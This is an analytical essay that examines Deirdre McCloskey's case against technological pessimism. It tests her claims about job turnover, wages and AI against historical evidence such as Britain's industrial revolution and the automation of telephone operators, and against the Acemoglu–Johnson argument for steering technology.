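# Deirdre McCloskey on technological pessimism, job destruction and artificial intelligence

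## McCloskey's case that the pessimists have been wrong since 1800

Deirdre Nansen McCloskey is an American economic historian. She studied economics at Harvard in the 1960s, taught at the University of Chicago for twelve years, and now holds a chair in liberal thought at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington. On her website she calls herself a "Christian classical liberal", someone who wants the state to leave adults free to trade, speak and live as they choose. She has argued for more than a decade that people who expect innovation to run out, or to end in mass unemployment, have misread the last two centuries.

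### The Great Enrichment

McCloskey's argument starts from the rise in incomes since 1800. In *Liberalism Caused the Great Enrichment*, McCloskey (2024) estimates that from the earliest times until 1800 the average person lived on $2 or $3 a day in today's prices. By 1800 the richest countries, such as Holland and Britain, had reached perhaps $6. The world average is now about $45 to $50, roughly the level of Brazil. She calls this rise the Great Enrichment. The podcast summary in the Becker Friedman Institute's *Liberalism and the Great Enrichment* (2025) gives her usual short version, from $2 to $50.

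The figures are rough, and she describes the historical ones as guesses. In a newspaper essay, McCloskey (2016) gave $3 a day then and $33 now, a factor of eleven, whereas her 2024 figures imply a factor between 15 and 25. She also often speaks of a 3,000 percent rise, or a factor of about 30, which fits Britain or Japan better than the whole world. Her main point holds even with the lowest of these figures, because an elevenfold rise in two centuries has no earlier parallel.

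Its cause is more contested. Many economists have credited the accumulation of capital through saving and investment. In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, McCloskey objected that people have always invested, whether in irrigation, Roman roads or the seed that medieval peasants held back from each harvest. She added that investment on its own soon brings diminishing returns, as a household finds when it buys a third or fourth car. By her argument, capital accumulation is too old to explain a change that began around 1800, and its returns diminish too quickly to explain the size of that change. She also tests common law, science, overseas empire and railways against the timing, place and size of the change, and rejects each as the original cause, though some were necessary in the way that oxygen is necessary for a barn fire.

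Her own candidate is equality of permission, meaning everyone's freedom to try new ventures without approval from superiors or the state. The idea took hold in Holland, Britain and the North American colonies in the eighteenth century, and ordinary people began to "have a go", as she likes to put it. Mounk objected that steep hierarchies of sex, class and empire still existed in 1850. She answered that permission spread slowly, with the abolition of slavery in the British Empire in 1833 as its first great victory. Her answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a slowly spreading cause can fit a wide range of dates. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, a 2025 Nobel laureate, agrees with her that ideas drove growth but gives science a much larger part in it.

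If capital made the world rich, growth should fade as returns fall. McCloskey instead credits permission to venture, which has no built-in limit, so she expects growth to continue unless people stop it "with bloody war or panicked policy". She therefore sees pessimism as dangerous as well as mistaken, because frightened governments restrict the ventures that raise incomes.

### The Piketty review and its critics

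McCloskey set out the case against pessimism most fully in a 2014 review essay on *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, by the French economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty argued that when the return on capital exceeds the growth rate of the economy, inherited fortunes tend to outgrow everyone else's income. McCloskey treats this as the latest in a line of worries that began with Thomas Malthus, David Ricardo and Karl Marx and that returns "in a new version every half generation or so". *McCloskey on Piketty and Friends*, by the economist John Cochrane (2014), reproduces her list of more than forty past worries, from greed and alienation to monopoly, post-war stagnation and overpaid chief executives. In *How Piketty Misses The Point*, a shorter version for Cato, McCloskey (2016) remarks that "pessimism sells" and that people like to hear the world is going to hell.

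Some of these worries were forecasts that plainly failed. As McCloskey recalls in *Relax economic pessimists the sky will not fall* (2016), the classical economists expected landlords, or in Marx's case capitalists, to absorb the national product while wages stayed at subsistence. British real income per head is now about 30 times what it was. But much of the long list consists of complaints about how markets work, such as business cycles or externalities (costs that fall on bystanders). Average income can rise thirtyfold while recessions keep coming, so the Great Enrichment does not refute anyone who worried about recessions. Cochrane, who shares McCloskey's optimism, considered the economist Robert Gordon's fear that innovation will run out "a much more coherent worry", because McCloskey's whole account depends on innovation.

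Other readers were less friendly. Phil Ryan (2015), in *The Rhetoric of McCloskey*, accuses her of building straw opponents. His best, though minor, example concerns a sentence she quoted from Piketty's page 6 to show that he does not understand how high prices lead to more supply. A note to that page mentions just such a response, the discovery of new oil deposits. Ryan points out that she had consulted the French edition, where the note is at the foot of the page. He also objects that she treats r > g as enough by itself to make inequality grow without end, when Piketty further assumes that owners save enough of their returns and that r does not fall too quickly as capital accumulates. *The mismeasure of Capital* (2016), a response in the journal that had published the review, repeats the charge of straw men. It also rejects her three main arguments: that Piketty should count human capital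 (people's skills and education) as wealth, that he misunderstands supply, and that he should worry about poverty instead of inequality.

McCloskey seems not to have answered either critic. She returned to Piketty in 2022, reviewing two later books for the *Times Literary Supplement*, and called him "a quantitative lawyer" rather than an economist.

The text supports Ryan on the supply note. His criticism does not refute the income figures, though, and he grants that growth has probably done more for the poor than direct transfers from the rich. But industrial countries also adopted public schooling, safety rules, trade-union rights and limits on working hours, and Ryan credits these with much of what makes modern life bearable.

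### Four alarms about machines

Piketty writes about wealth, and hardly anything on McCloskey's long list concerns machines. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) trace the separate history of the fear of machines in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*.

The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816, made no common forecast. In Nottingham, according to Mokyr and colleagues, the rioters cared more about low wages and work practices than about mechanisation itself, and in Lancashire machines were a convenient target in a quarrel with employers. The wool-croppers of Yorkshire, however, clearly wanted to slow the machines down. Any Luddite who feared for his own trade was right, because factories wiped out handloom weaving and frame knitting within a generation. The World Economic Forum's *Death to machines?* (2014) estimates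 that tens of thousands of families were pushed into pauperism. But unemployment did not spread across the whole economy. The machines of the time could take over only a limited number of human activities, and they needed mechanics and supervisors. New products also opened new industries, so a weaver's child could become a telegraph operator.

Ricardo had believed that machinery benefited everyone, but in a chapter added to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1821 he concluded that it was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers". He reasoned from the idea of a wage fund, a stock of capital from which employers pay their workers. If a manufacturer with £1,000 for wages diverts £400 to build a machine, only £600 remains for wages, and some workers lose their jobs even if the manufacturer ends up richer. Ricardo thought this a fairly special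 case, and he expected higher productivity to bring more saving and, eventually, more demand for labour. By the late nineteenth century living standards were visibly rising and mainstream economists had largely dropped the question.

John Maynard Keynes is the most misread of the four. His 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* made the phrase "technological unemployment" famous, and people often cite it as a prophecy of joblessness. But Keynes opened by criticizing what he called "a bad attack of economic pessimism". He blamed the troubles of the time on "the growing-pains of over-rapid changes", and described technological unemployment as "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He expected a lasting increase in leisure, with a working week of fifteen hours within a century. That forecast was too hopeful, although it was less foolish than it now looks. Mokyr and colleagues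 note that the American manufacturing week had shrunk from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and that the same rate of decline would have brought it to about 25 hours by 2015.

The labour economist Ewan Clague made a firmer prediction of job loss in 1935, writing that machines would go on displacing workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them. That fear returned in the United States in the early 1960s, when factories and offices were installing computers and automatic controls. Unemployment had reached nearly 7 percent in 1961. In 1964 academics and activists sent President Johnson *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum which predicted that computer-run production would need fewer and fewer workers and proposed a guaranteed income for everyone. A national commission reported in 1966 that slow growth in demand was the main cause of the unemployment. By 1969, after a large tax cut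 and with war spending high, the unemployment rate had fallen to 3.5 percent.

McCloskey takes up only part of this history. In *The Myth of Technological Unemployment*, published by Reason in 2017, she writes that Keynes and Ricardo both believed we would lose jobs to technology, and that "They were wrong." She mentions neither the Luddites nor the 1960s scare by name, though she does retell a story about Walter Reuther, the post-war car workers' leader, who supposedly asked a Ford manager how he would get the robots to buy Fords. Keynes and Ricardo are odd choices, because they expected disruption followed by recovery, which is close to her own position. Clague and the 1964 memorandum, which made the mistake she has in mind, would have supported her argument better. Ryan's complaint about her reading of Piketty, that she turns a qualified claim into a flat one, applies here too.

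In a passage from *Bourgeois Equality* quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016), she says that good economists fall into the error because they leave persuasion out of the national product. As machines take over manual work, she says, more paid work consists of making decisions and persuading others to accept them.

### Fear of job loss and fear of stagnation

McCloskey conflates two fears that Mokyr and colleagues distinguish. People who fear job loss assume that technology will keep improving, perhaps faster than before, and that machines will take over work. People who fear stagnation think the great inventions have already been made and that growth will be too slow. Both fears are hard to hold about the same economy at once, because if invention slows to almost nothing, there will be few new machines to displace workers.

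Gordon is a stagnation pessimist who argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that progress has slowed and faces "headwinds". Yet McCloskey names him in 2017, alongside Keynes and Ricardo, as an economist who was wrong about technology and jobs. She next names Tyler Cowen, who is harder to classify. Mokyr and colleagues count him among the stagnation pessimists because of his earlier work, but *Average Is Over*, the book she cites, is about machines and workers. Cowen predicts there that people who work well with intelligent machines will prosper and that many others will see their pay stall. One could accept this forecast of a divided labour market without expecting mass unemployment.

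The distinction matters because each fear has to be tested against different evidence. The growth record is direct evidence against the stagnation pessimists, and McCloskey has good grounds for citing the Keynesian economists of the late 1930s and 1940s who predicted lasting stagnation just before decades of rapid growth. But that record does not settle the question of jobs, because income per head could in principle keep rising while a growing share of people had no work and the gains went to the owners of the machines. To answer that fear, she needs figures on employment and pay, and the 2017 article supplies some.

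### How much a failed forecast counts

McCloskey likes a question that the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay asked in 1830: why, "when we see nothing but improvement behind us", should we expect deterioration ahead? Macaulay imagined a Britain of fifty million people in 1930, far better fed and housed, and he was close to right. But he wrote in the year the Swing riots began, when farm labourers smashed threshing machines, and not everyone could see the improvement as clearly as others.

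A rule from the mathematician Laplace gives a rough estimate of how much past failures should lower one's confidence in the next alarm. Someone who starts with no view about how often such alarms come true, and then sees n of them fail, should put the chance that the next one comes true at 1/(n + 2). The alarms from Clague and the 1964 memorandum clearly failed. So did a prediction that Jeremy Rifkin cited approvingly in 1995, that within thirty years 2 percent of the world's labour force could produce everything people demanded. Three failures put the chance at one in five. Adding the forty-odd worries from the Piketty review lowers it to about 2 percent. The arithmetic is crude and the cases are hardly independent, but it shows that the estimate depends heavily on which worries count as the same kind of thing, and most of the forty are different in kind from these three.

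Her remark that pessimism sells is useful within limits. If writers raise alarms whatever the evidence, a new alarm is little evidence of a real threat, but that does not make the alarm false. Reason's *Are Robots Going to Steal Our Jobs* (2017) quotes the labour economist David Autor, who calls two centuries of such predictions "arrogant" but also says that "every time is different".

A forecast can also fail because people acted on it. Ryan's schools and labour laws, and the American tax cut of 1964, were partly responses to problems pessimists had pointed out. McCloskey would answer that such measures are tiny beside growth. Giving workers all the profits in the American economy would make them about 20 percent better off, as a one-time gain, compared with a rise of up to 2,900 percent since 1800. This reply is strong for average income but weaker for unemployment, where a few percentage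 points matter a great deal.

Optimists' forecasts should be checked too. In 2016 McCloskey wrote that world income per person was growing at about 4 percent a year, fast enough to double in 18 years. In 2024 she still predicted enrichment, but cited an expected rate of about 2 percent, at which doubling takes 36 years.

How much the record since 1800 tells us about the future depends on why the old alarms proved wrong. Mokyr and colleagues attribute this to machines being able to do only a limited number of things, which let people move on to the rest. They found it "frighteningly plausible" that machines able to reason, read and hear would break the pattern, though they added that others had said as much before. In *King Ludd is Still Dead*, published by Project Syndicate, Kenneth Rogoff accepts that displaced workers have by and large found other jobs, but asks "but for how much longer?"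 Answering him requires evidence about where displaced workers go and why employers want them there, which a count of failed predictions does not provide.

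## How jobs disappear, how workers are reabsorbed and what happens to wages

In the 2017 Reason article, McCloskey expects workers who lose their jobs to new techniques to find others, and she reasons that most must have done so in the past. New techniques have destroyed jobs on a vast scale for two centuries. If the people who lost them had never worked again, unemployment would have grown to half the workforce. But American unemployment was around 5 percent when she wrote, and she puts it at 10 percent in a bad year.

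The argument is valid up to that last step, and it refutes the crude belief that each job lost to a machine leaves one more person permanently out of work. The last step is a forecast, and it depends on why people found new work.

### Two centuries of vanished jobs

McCloskey's largest example of job loss is farming. In 1800 four out of five Americans worked on farms, and now one in 50 does. *Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!*, an essay by an economic historian, adds that many displaced farm workers went to the railroads. By 1910 the railroads employed one American worker in 20, and most of those jobs later disappeared too. AT&T alone had 350,000 manual telephone operators in the late 1940s. Hundreds of thousands of elevator operators lost their jobs in the 1950s, when passengers began to push buttons themselves. Video stores employed well over 100,000 people in 2000, yet, as she puts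 it, "our street corners are not filled with former video store clerks".

The farm case is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the decline was so slow. Farming's share of the workforce fell from 80 percent to 2 percent over some 217 years, an average decline of about 1.7 percent a year. If people work for 40 years, about 2.5 percent of them retire each year. At the average pace, farming could have shrunk this far without any farmer losing his living in mid-career, because farmers' children took other jobs. The real decline was uneven and ruined many farmers, but it is mainly evidence that new generations find new work, which is easier than finding it at 45. Video stores closed much faster, so they are a better test of how adult workers fare, though their clerks had little specialised skill to lose.

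### The turnover arithmetic

McCloskey's main statistic is that, of about 160 million American jobs, 1.7 million vanish every month. She calls this normal "creative destruction", the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for new products and methods replacing old firms and jobs. This gross figure counts every job lost, while the evening news reports the net change, which is the number of jobs created that month minus the number lost.

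Losing 1.7 million of 160 million jobs a month is a monthly loss of 1.06 percent. If nobody who lost a job found another, 12 percent of workers would be idle after a year and 32 percent after three years, which McCloskey rounds to a third. In a 2026 interview at Boise State University, she gave a slightly higher rate of one job in seven every year. At that rate, 37 percent would be idle after three years.

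She says the 1.7 million are positions that no longer exist, and that the figure excludes people who quit. She gives no source, and official statistics suggest that she may have confused two different counts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey July 2026* (2026) puts "layoffs and discharges" at 1.8 million in June 2026 and quits at 3.2 million. The first figure is close to hers, but it counts people whom employers let go, including seasonal staff and workers fired for misconduct, and the employer may fill the same position a week later.

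The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to counting positions. It adds up the jobs lost at every private workplace that shrank or closed, and finds 7.2 million in the last quarter of 2025, or about 2.4 million a month. So if McCloskey meant vanished positions, her monthly figure is too low. Over the four quarters of 2025, gross losses were 30.0 million and gross gains were 30.3 million, a net gain of 323,000. Thirty million is about 23 percent of private jobs, but it overstates the loss over a full year. A workplace that shrinks in spring and recovers by autumn adds to the quarterly losses but not to the annual ones, so an annual loss of one job in seven is plausible.

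Neither series records why a job ended. A workplace may shrink because it lost a contract, a rival opened nearby or a machine took over the work. The workplace count also misses some technological change, because an office that dismisses a typist and hires a programmer has the same headcount as before. Technology's share of the turnover is unknown, and McCloskey does not estimate it.

She nevertheless calls the gross figure "the relevant one for worries about technological unemployment". It is relevant in showing how many people the labour market can re-employ in an ordinary month, but most turnover does not eliminate the occupation. A cook laid off from one restaurant can usually find work at another, whereas a new machine may remove the same job from every employer in town.

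The calculation also refutes only an extreme view, in which none of the displaced ever works again. If 5 percent of her 1.7 million a month never did, they would number about a million a year, or ten million in a decade, equal to more than 6 percent of all jobs. Some of them would retire or stop looking for work, and the unemployment rate would not count them. A low rate therefore rules out the catastrophe she describes, but not a smaller lasting loss.

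### Two routes to higher wages

McCloskey says that people find new jobs and that automation raises real wages, meaning pay measured by what it can buy. In her account, workers with better tools produce more, so employers can pay them more. People leave "wretched" assembly lines and put on white coats to monitor the robots. She adds that robots make goods cheaper, so even an unchanged wage buys more.

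McCloskey accepts that some displaced car workers end up with lower pay, but she says their union had probably pushed their old wages above what they could earn elsewhere, at the expense of car buyers. That may be true of Detroit, but as a general rule it makes her claim hard to test, because she can credit the machine for any rise in pay and blame the union for any fall.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer a fuller account of how machines affect wages, which *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises. Firms divide the tasks of production between workers and machines, and machines take over more tasks as they become cheaper or better. The result for wages depends on three things. When a machine takes over a task, demand for labour falls, which is called the displacement effect. Higher productivity raises output and so increases demand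 for labour in the remaining tasks. New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines also raise demand. The review gives app developers and drone pilots as examples of such work.

A simple identity shows how these forces combine:

average real wage = labour's share of output × output per worker

Suppose a machine raises output per worker by 10 percent but cuts labour's share of output from 60 percent to 54 percent. The average real wage then falls by 1 percent. If the share falls only to 57 percent, the wage rises by 4.5 percent. McCloskey argues that better tools raise wages by raising output per worker, but she says nothing about labour's share. She is right about workers who use the new tools, but a machine that does the whole task doesn't need a worker to use it.

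The evidence on recent decades is mixed. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026) cites research by David Autor and colleagues which found that most Americans now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, and this strongly supports McCloskey. But the same paper cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that each additional robot per thousand American workers lowered wages by 0.42 percent and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that over the previous three decades displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while the creation of new tasks had weakened. McCloskey's statement that robots and software "have actually raised real wages" is too sweeping, because some machines raise wages and others lower them, and the balance has changed over time.

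### Britain from 1780 to 1840

Britain's industrial revolution is the hardest historical test for McCloskey's claim about wages, because workers there were slow to benefit from the machines. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 percent and the real wage by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

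By Allen's account, the new techniques increased demand for capital, which was scarce, so the return on it rose from about 10 percent to over 20 percent. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent to around half. Owners saved much of their profit and invested it. By the middle of the century, investment had caught up with what the new techniques required, and from then on wages grew along with productivity.

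Economic historians dispute these figures. The 12 percent figure comes from a wage index by Charles Feinstein. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, points out that Allen's own index gives 18 percent, and that later estimates by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf and by Gregory Clark are much higher. Crafts also corrects the rise in output per worker to 39 percent.

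| Estimate for Britain, 1780–1840 | Total rise | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% | 0.19% |
| Real wages, Allen's index | 18% | 0.28% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | 0.50% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% | 0.64% |
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% | 0.63% |
| Output per worker, Crafts | 39% | 0.55% |

Only Clark's series has wages growing faster than output. Allen finds it unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher series. But Crafts also rejects Allen's conclusion about labour's share. A family's standard of living depends on the prices of what it buys, whereas labour's share of output depends on the prices of what workers make. These prices diverged because exports such as cotton cloth were becoming much cheaper. Using the prices of what workers made, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8 percent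 in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860. The share going to profits still grew, but at the expense of landowners' rents.

Crafts's version suits McCloskey better than Allen's does. If labour kept its share, owners did not gain from the machines at the workers' expense, and wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. Population was also growing by more than 1 percent a year, which Crafts estimates would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier times. Even so, real wages rose only 11.6 percent in the fifty years to 1820, a period longer than most working lives. McCloskey's second route, through cheaper goods, had little effect in these decades because the goods that machines made cheaper were a limited part of what working families bought.

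### Weavers and telephone operators

National averages also don't show what happened to the people whose trade disappeared. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers*, which draws on work by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, describes two groups of English textile workers. Spinning machines displaced home spinners from the 1770s but also made yarn cheap and plentiful, so many spinners could turn to weaving it by hand. Power looms arrived about a generation later. Each loom could do the work of 10 to 20 hand weavers and created few factory jobs.

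Handloom weavers in the cotton industry earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and less than 100 pence in 1820. These wages are not adjusted for prices, and the end of the Napoleonic Wars brought a slump, so power looms do not account for the whole fall. Factory workers earned only about 120 pence a week throughout the period, so even a weaver who found work in a mill would have earned half as much as in 1806.

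American telephone operators provide much better evidence, because the date their job was automated in each city is known. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T replaced local operators with dial equipment across more than half of its network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched at different times. Lawrence and Lowell, for example, were similar Massachusetts mill towns ten miles apart, but Lawrence switched to dialling in 1924 and Lowell in 1939. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators there fell by 50 to 80 percent.

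Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,000 operators from one census to the next to learn what became of the women who lost these jobs. Most women changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers traced them through family trees on a genealogy website. They compared the operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods, in cities with and without the new equipment. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working if their city had adopted the equipment. Among operators of all ages who were still working, those from cities that had adopted it were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. McCloskey's union explanation hardly fits these operators, because company unions had replaced their independent ones in the early 1920s.

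Women who entered the labour market later did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross compared women aged 16 to 25 in 261 smaller cities that had changed over by 1940 with women of the same age in some 2,600 that had not. Among the white, American-born women they studied, the changeover removed operator jobs equal to 0.66 percent of the age group. The proportion in work rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, though the margin of error is wide enough that a loss as large as the vanished jobs remains just possible. Other jobs grew, chiefly secretarial work and, for the youngest women, lower-paid restaurant work. Most of the additional secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries locally before, which fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's idea of new tasks.

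Neither of McCloskey's two routes explains this recovery. Dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone a year, and telephone charges usually went up after a changeover. Young women found work because employers elsewhere in town had uses for them. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, where employers had fewer uses for them, employment among young women did fall after a changeover.

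The slow pace of automation also helped. AT&T took nearly a century to automate the job fully. In a separate study, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this to the many other parts of the business that depended on operators. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year anyway, so much of the adjustment fell on women who never became operators, just as much of the decline of farming fell on farmers' children.

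### Consumers' gains and workers' losses

McCloskey acknowledges that people lose their jobs, but she argues that the point of an economy is "production for consumption, not protection of existing jobs". A country could save every job by stopping all innovation, but then everyone's income would stay the same for ever, which is "not so nice if you're poor or young". She borrows a test from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which society people would choose if they did not know their place in it. Her choice is between a society that protects all jobs but stagnates, with high youth unemployment, and one with flexible labour laws, where growth lifts up the poor.

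Her reply is convincing over two centuries, since almost nobody would choose to be born into the world of 1800 to keep the handloom weavers in work. The operators' case also supports part of it, because protecting their jobs would have favoured older women over younger ones, who adapted well. Her reply is less convincing over a single lifetime. The weaver of 1820 suffered his loss in his own lifetime, while most of the gain went to people not yet born. Her version of Rawls's test also leaves out a third society, which permits innovation and compensates the people it displaces. If the gains are much larger than the losses, that society could afford the compensation. McCloskey objects that "we can't subsidize 1.7 million people a month". But by her own argument most of those people find other work, so a government would need to compensate only the ones with lasting losses.

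### The premise about other work

McCloskey's forecast from the historical record also assumes that people whose jobs disappear can find other work in which they are worth hiring. The essay on post-Fordism states a version of this assumption outright when it says that better tools raise pay because "the tool, without the person, is useless". That was true of the threshing machine, which left plenty of other work on the farm. The power loom also needed a person, but not a skilled hand weaver, and the dial telephone needed no local operator.

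Economists often defend the premise with comparative advantage, the principle that a less productive party can still gain by doing the work in which its disadvantage is smallest. This explains why displaced workers may still have useful work to do, but it does not determine what that work will pay. They will be worth hiring at a wage they can live on only if machines leave enough valuable tasks undone, and if employers want those tasks done in places the workers can reach and with skills they have or can learn. The spinners of the 1770s could meet these conditions because weaving was still done by hand, but most weavers could not a generation later.

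## How she applies the argument to robots and AI

McCloskey has written about robots and jobs, and separately about AI, but her known pieces on AI don't cover jobs. Her forecast for AI and employment therefore has to be inferred mostly from her older argument.

### From driverless trucks to chatbots

In the 2017 Reason article, she writes about factory robots and driverless vehicles. She mentions the fear that autonomous vehicles will replace America's 3.5 million truck drivers and treats this as ordinary turnover. By her figure of 1.7 million vanished jobs a month, losing every trucking job at once would equal about two months of normal losses. Spread over twenty years, it would add less than 1 percent to the monthly figure. She doesn't make this calculation, but it follows from her figure and is fairly reassuring about trucking. It is less reassuring about a technology that enters many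 occupations within a few years, because displaced drivers would then have fewer other jobs to move into.

Her first known piece on AI itself, *The AI Panic is Insane* (2023), is a short column about the risk of human extinction. Hundreds of technology leaders had recently signed a statement that ranked this risk with pandemics and nuclear war, and she feared that Congress would regulate AI in a panic. The column opens with a remark about Brazil and seems to belong to her weekly series for the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo. She later collected more than a hundred columns from that series in *Liberdade* (2025).

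McCloskey replies that tools have always done some of our thinking. A bow does part of the aiming that a spear-thrower has to do, and card-controlled looms spared weavers from thinking about which colour came next. She quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as people learn to do more important things without thinking about them. Her last example is language, "probably the most dangerous artificial intelligence machine ever", which technology leaders can use to scare everyone else. She takes it as obvious that the state should not regulate language.

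She concedes more than her title suggests, accepting that arrows and cars could get out of hand and even cause extinction. She answers that the same is true of many novelties, such as atomic bombs. But governments control atomic bombs more tightly than almost anything else, so the comparison supports the statement's signatories. Language is also a weak example, since states punish fraud and threats. Her own principles allow for such rules. In *Equality of Permission* (2024), an essay on liberalism, she lists "Russians with their atomic bombs" among the dangers that justify having a state. Whether AI belongs on that list depends on how likely a disaster is and what regulation would cost, and she estimates neither.

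She wrote a second piece, "AI Is Nothing New", for *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (2024), a Reason feature with contributions by David Brin, Robin Hanson, Mike Godwin and others. She starts from a definition of AI as a computer system that performs tasks that normally need human intelligence, such as translation. She grants that AI in this sense is "pretty cool, and pretty new", but thinks that without the word "computer" the definition covers all "human creativity frozen in human practices and human machines", including a printed phrase book. The one harm she mentions is face recognition, which lets the Chinese Communist Party watch its citizens around the clock. She ends by telling readers to calm down and "watch out for regulation".

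Comparing translation software to a phrase book is a good way to show where the software's intelligence comes from, because both store the work of earlier people. But the comparison is a poor guide to employment, because a phrase book can't follow the reply and so hardly threatens an interpreter, while software that translates speech as people talk may do the interpreter's whole job.

McCloskey added little to this argument in 2026. In *Presents*, the interview at Boise State University, she advised students who feel that opportunity is shrinking to think about a lifetime of work instead of their first job. She denied that there is "great technological unemployment", but she was describing the present, and AI did not come up. When Mounk mentioned China's position in AI, she talked about free research and electric cars. None of the 23 chapter titles in her new book, also called *Equality of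 Permission*, mentions AI or jobs.

McCloskey claims that new machines have never caused lasting mass unemployment and that AI is a tool like earlier ones. Together, these claims imply that AI won't cause lasting mass unemployment either. She would probably accept that conclusion, but she has not argued for it in print, and most of the doubt is about whether AI is like earlier tools.

### Her advice to governments

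McCloskey bases her policy advice largely on the belief that nobody can foresee where new work will appear. She opposes protecting existing jobs because she thinks it shuts out the young. Her examples are young Greeks and young black South Africans, and she puts unemployment at 50 percent in both groups. Greece is a doubtful example, because its economy had recently shrunk by about a quarter, and that alone would have kept many young people out of work.

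She also opposes government-directed retraining. She writes in Reason that officials in Washington will end up "teaching people to be machinists for companies that won't exist". In her view, workers know better what they can learn and where they are willing to live. By her count, hundreds of thousands moved to North Dakota during its oil boom, and she added in Boise that people left when it ended.

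The oil boom shows that workers respond quickly to high pay they can see. It is harder for a fifty-year-old truck driver whose occupation is shrinking, because he must guess which skills will pay in ten years, and he can't predict that any better than Washington can. He has a strong reason to choose carefully because a mistake would hurt him, but he may not be able to afford a second attempt. A government could pay for training and let him choose it, through a voucher like the Swedish school vouchers McCloskey praised to Mounk. The 2017 article does not consider training vouchers.

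McCloskey recommends flexible labour law, which makes it easy to hire, dismiss and move. She applies Rawls's test of choosing a society before knowing one's place in it, and asks people to choose also whether decisions should be made by bureaucrats who hand out subsidies or by workers who run their own lives. The test is a good argument against job protection, because someone who might turn out to be an unemployed 20-year-old has no reason to favour rules that suit older employees. It is a weaker one against compensation for displaced workers, because Rawls thought people in this position would look first at how the worst-off fared. McCloskey rejects his wider politics in her 2024 essay, where she treats equality of opportunity as a utopian aim.

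She accepts some public help. She told Mounk that she used to favour a broad safety net but slowly came to believe that it has "grave dangers", mainly because the rich and well organised capture it. She cited farm subsidies that go to rich farmers and the American drug industry's 1,500 registered lobbyists. She would be happy with a government that took ten percent of national income, compared with 55 percent in France, if it "really did help poor people" and defended the country.

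If she is right about jobs, that budget could provide generous help to those who need it. Suppose half of it, 5 percent of national income, went to people who cannot support themselves. If they made up 5 percent of the population, each could receive the average income per person. If machines left a quarter of the population in that position, each would receive a fifth of the average. So the small state she wants depends on her forecast, and someone less sure of it has a reason to want a government that could expand its help.

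### The quarrel over *Power and Progress*

In 2023 the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the Nobel prize with James Robinson the following year, published *Power and Progress*, a history of technology and prosperity over a thousand years. They argue that new technology does not automatically benefit workers. In earlier times, they write, ordinary people shared in the gains only when landowners and clergy were too weak to take the whole surplus. They apply the same argument to AI, and want governments to move businesses away from "excessive automation and surveillance" and towards tools that make good use of workers' skills. The policies they propose include subsidies for socially useful technologies, antitrust action against dominant firms, and education that adapts to new needs.

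McCloskey reviewed the book for the *Wall Street Journal*, and the Cato Institute carries the review on its website. She doubts that officials could do what Acemoglu and Johnson ask, because in her view it "remains a sacred mystery" how administrators in the Department of Commerce would know which way to steer or which skills people will need. She trusts the billions of decisions people make every day about what to buy, where to work and which ideas to try, because profit attracts imitators. For example, downtown department stores made fortunes, suburban shops copied them and took their customers, and then Jeff Bezos reinvented the mail-order catalogue. She argues that competition lowered prices at each step and that most of the gain went to consumers, who are also workers.

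The story explains how competition passes gains on to shoppers, but not what happened to the pay of people who worked in the shops, which is the question Acemoglu and Johnson raise. McCloskey grants that some poor workers "did not benefit in the short run", but says they have benefited enormously in the long run. In industrial Britain, though, the short run lasted for decades. Two of her other criticisms may be fair, but they don't show that machines raised wages. She faults Acemoglu and Johnson for praising the American Progressives without mentioning their interest in eugenics, and she points out that farm work had long hours too.

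She also writes that in 1960 four of the world's five billion people lived on $2 a day, but the world had only about three billion people then. Extreme poverty has still fallen a great deal, and she is right that any plan to redirect technology has to avoid damaging the growth that reduced it.

### The case for steering AI

Acemoglu and Johnson have since developed their position with David Autor. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) discusses their February 2026 paper for the Hamilton Project, a policy programme at the Brookings Institution. The three economists define pro-worker technologies, including AI, as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable". The blog's author contrasts the telephone switchboard, where the machine replaced the operator outright, with his own work. The internet lets him look up articles at his desk instead of walking to the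 library stacks, so he checks many more and does his job better. A tool may also create jobs that nobody had imagined.

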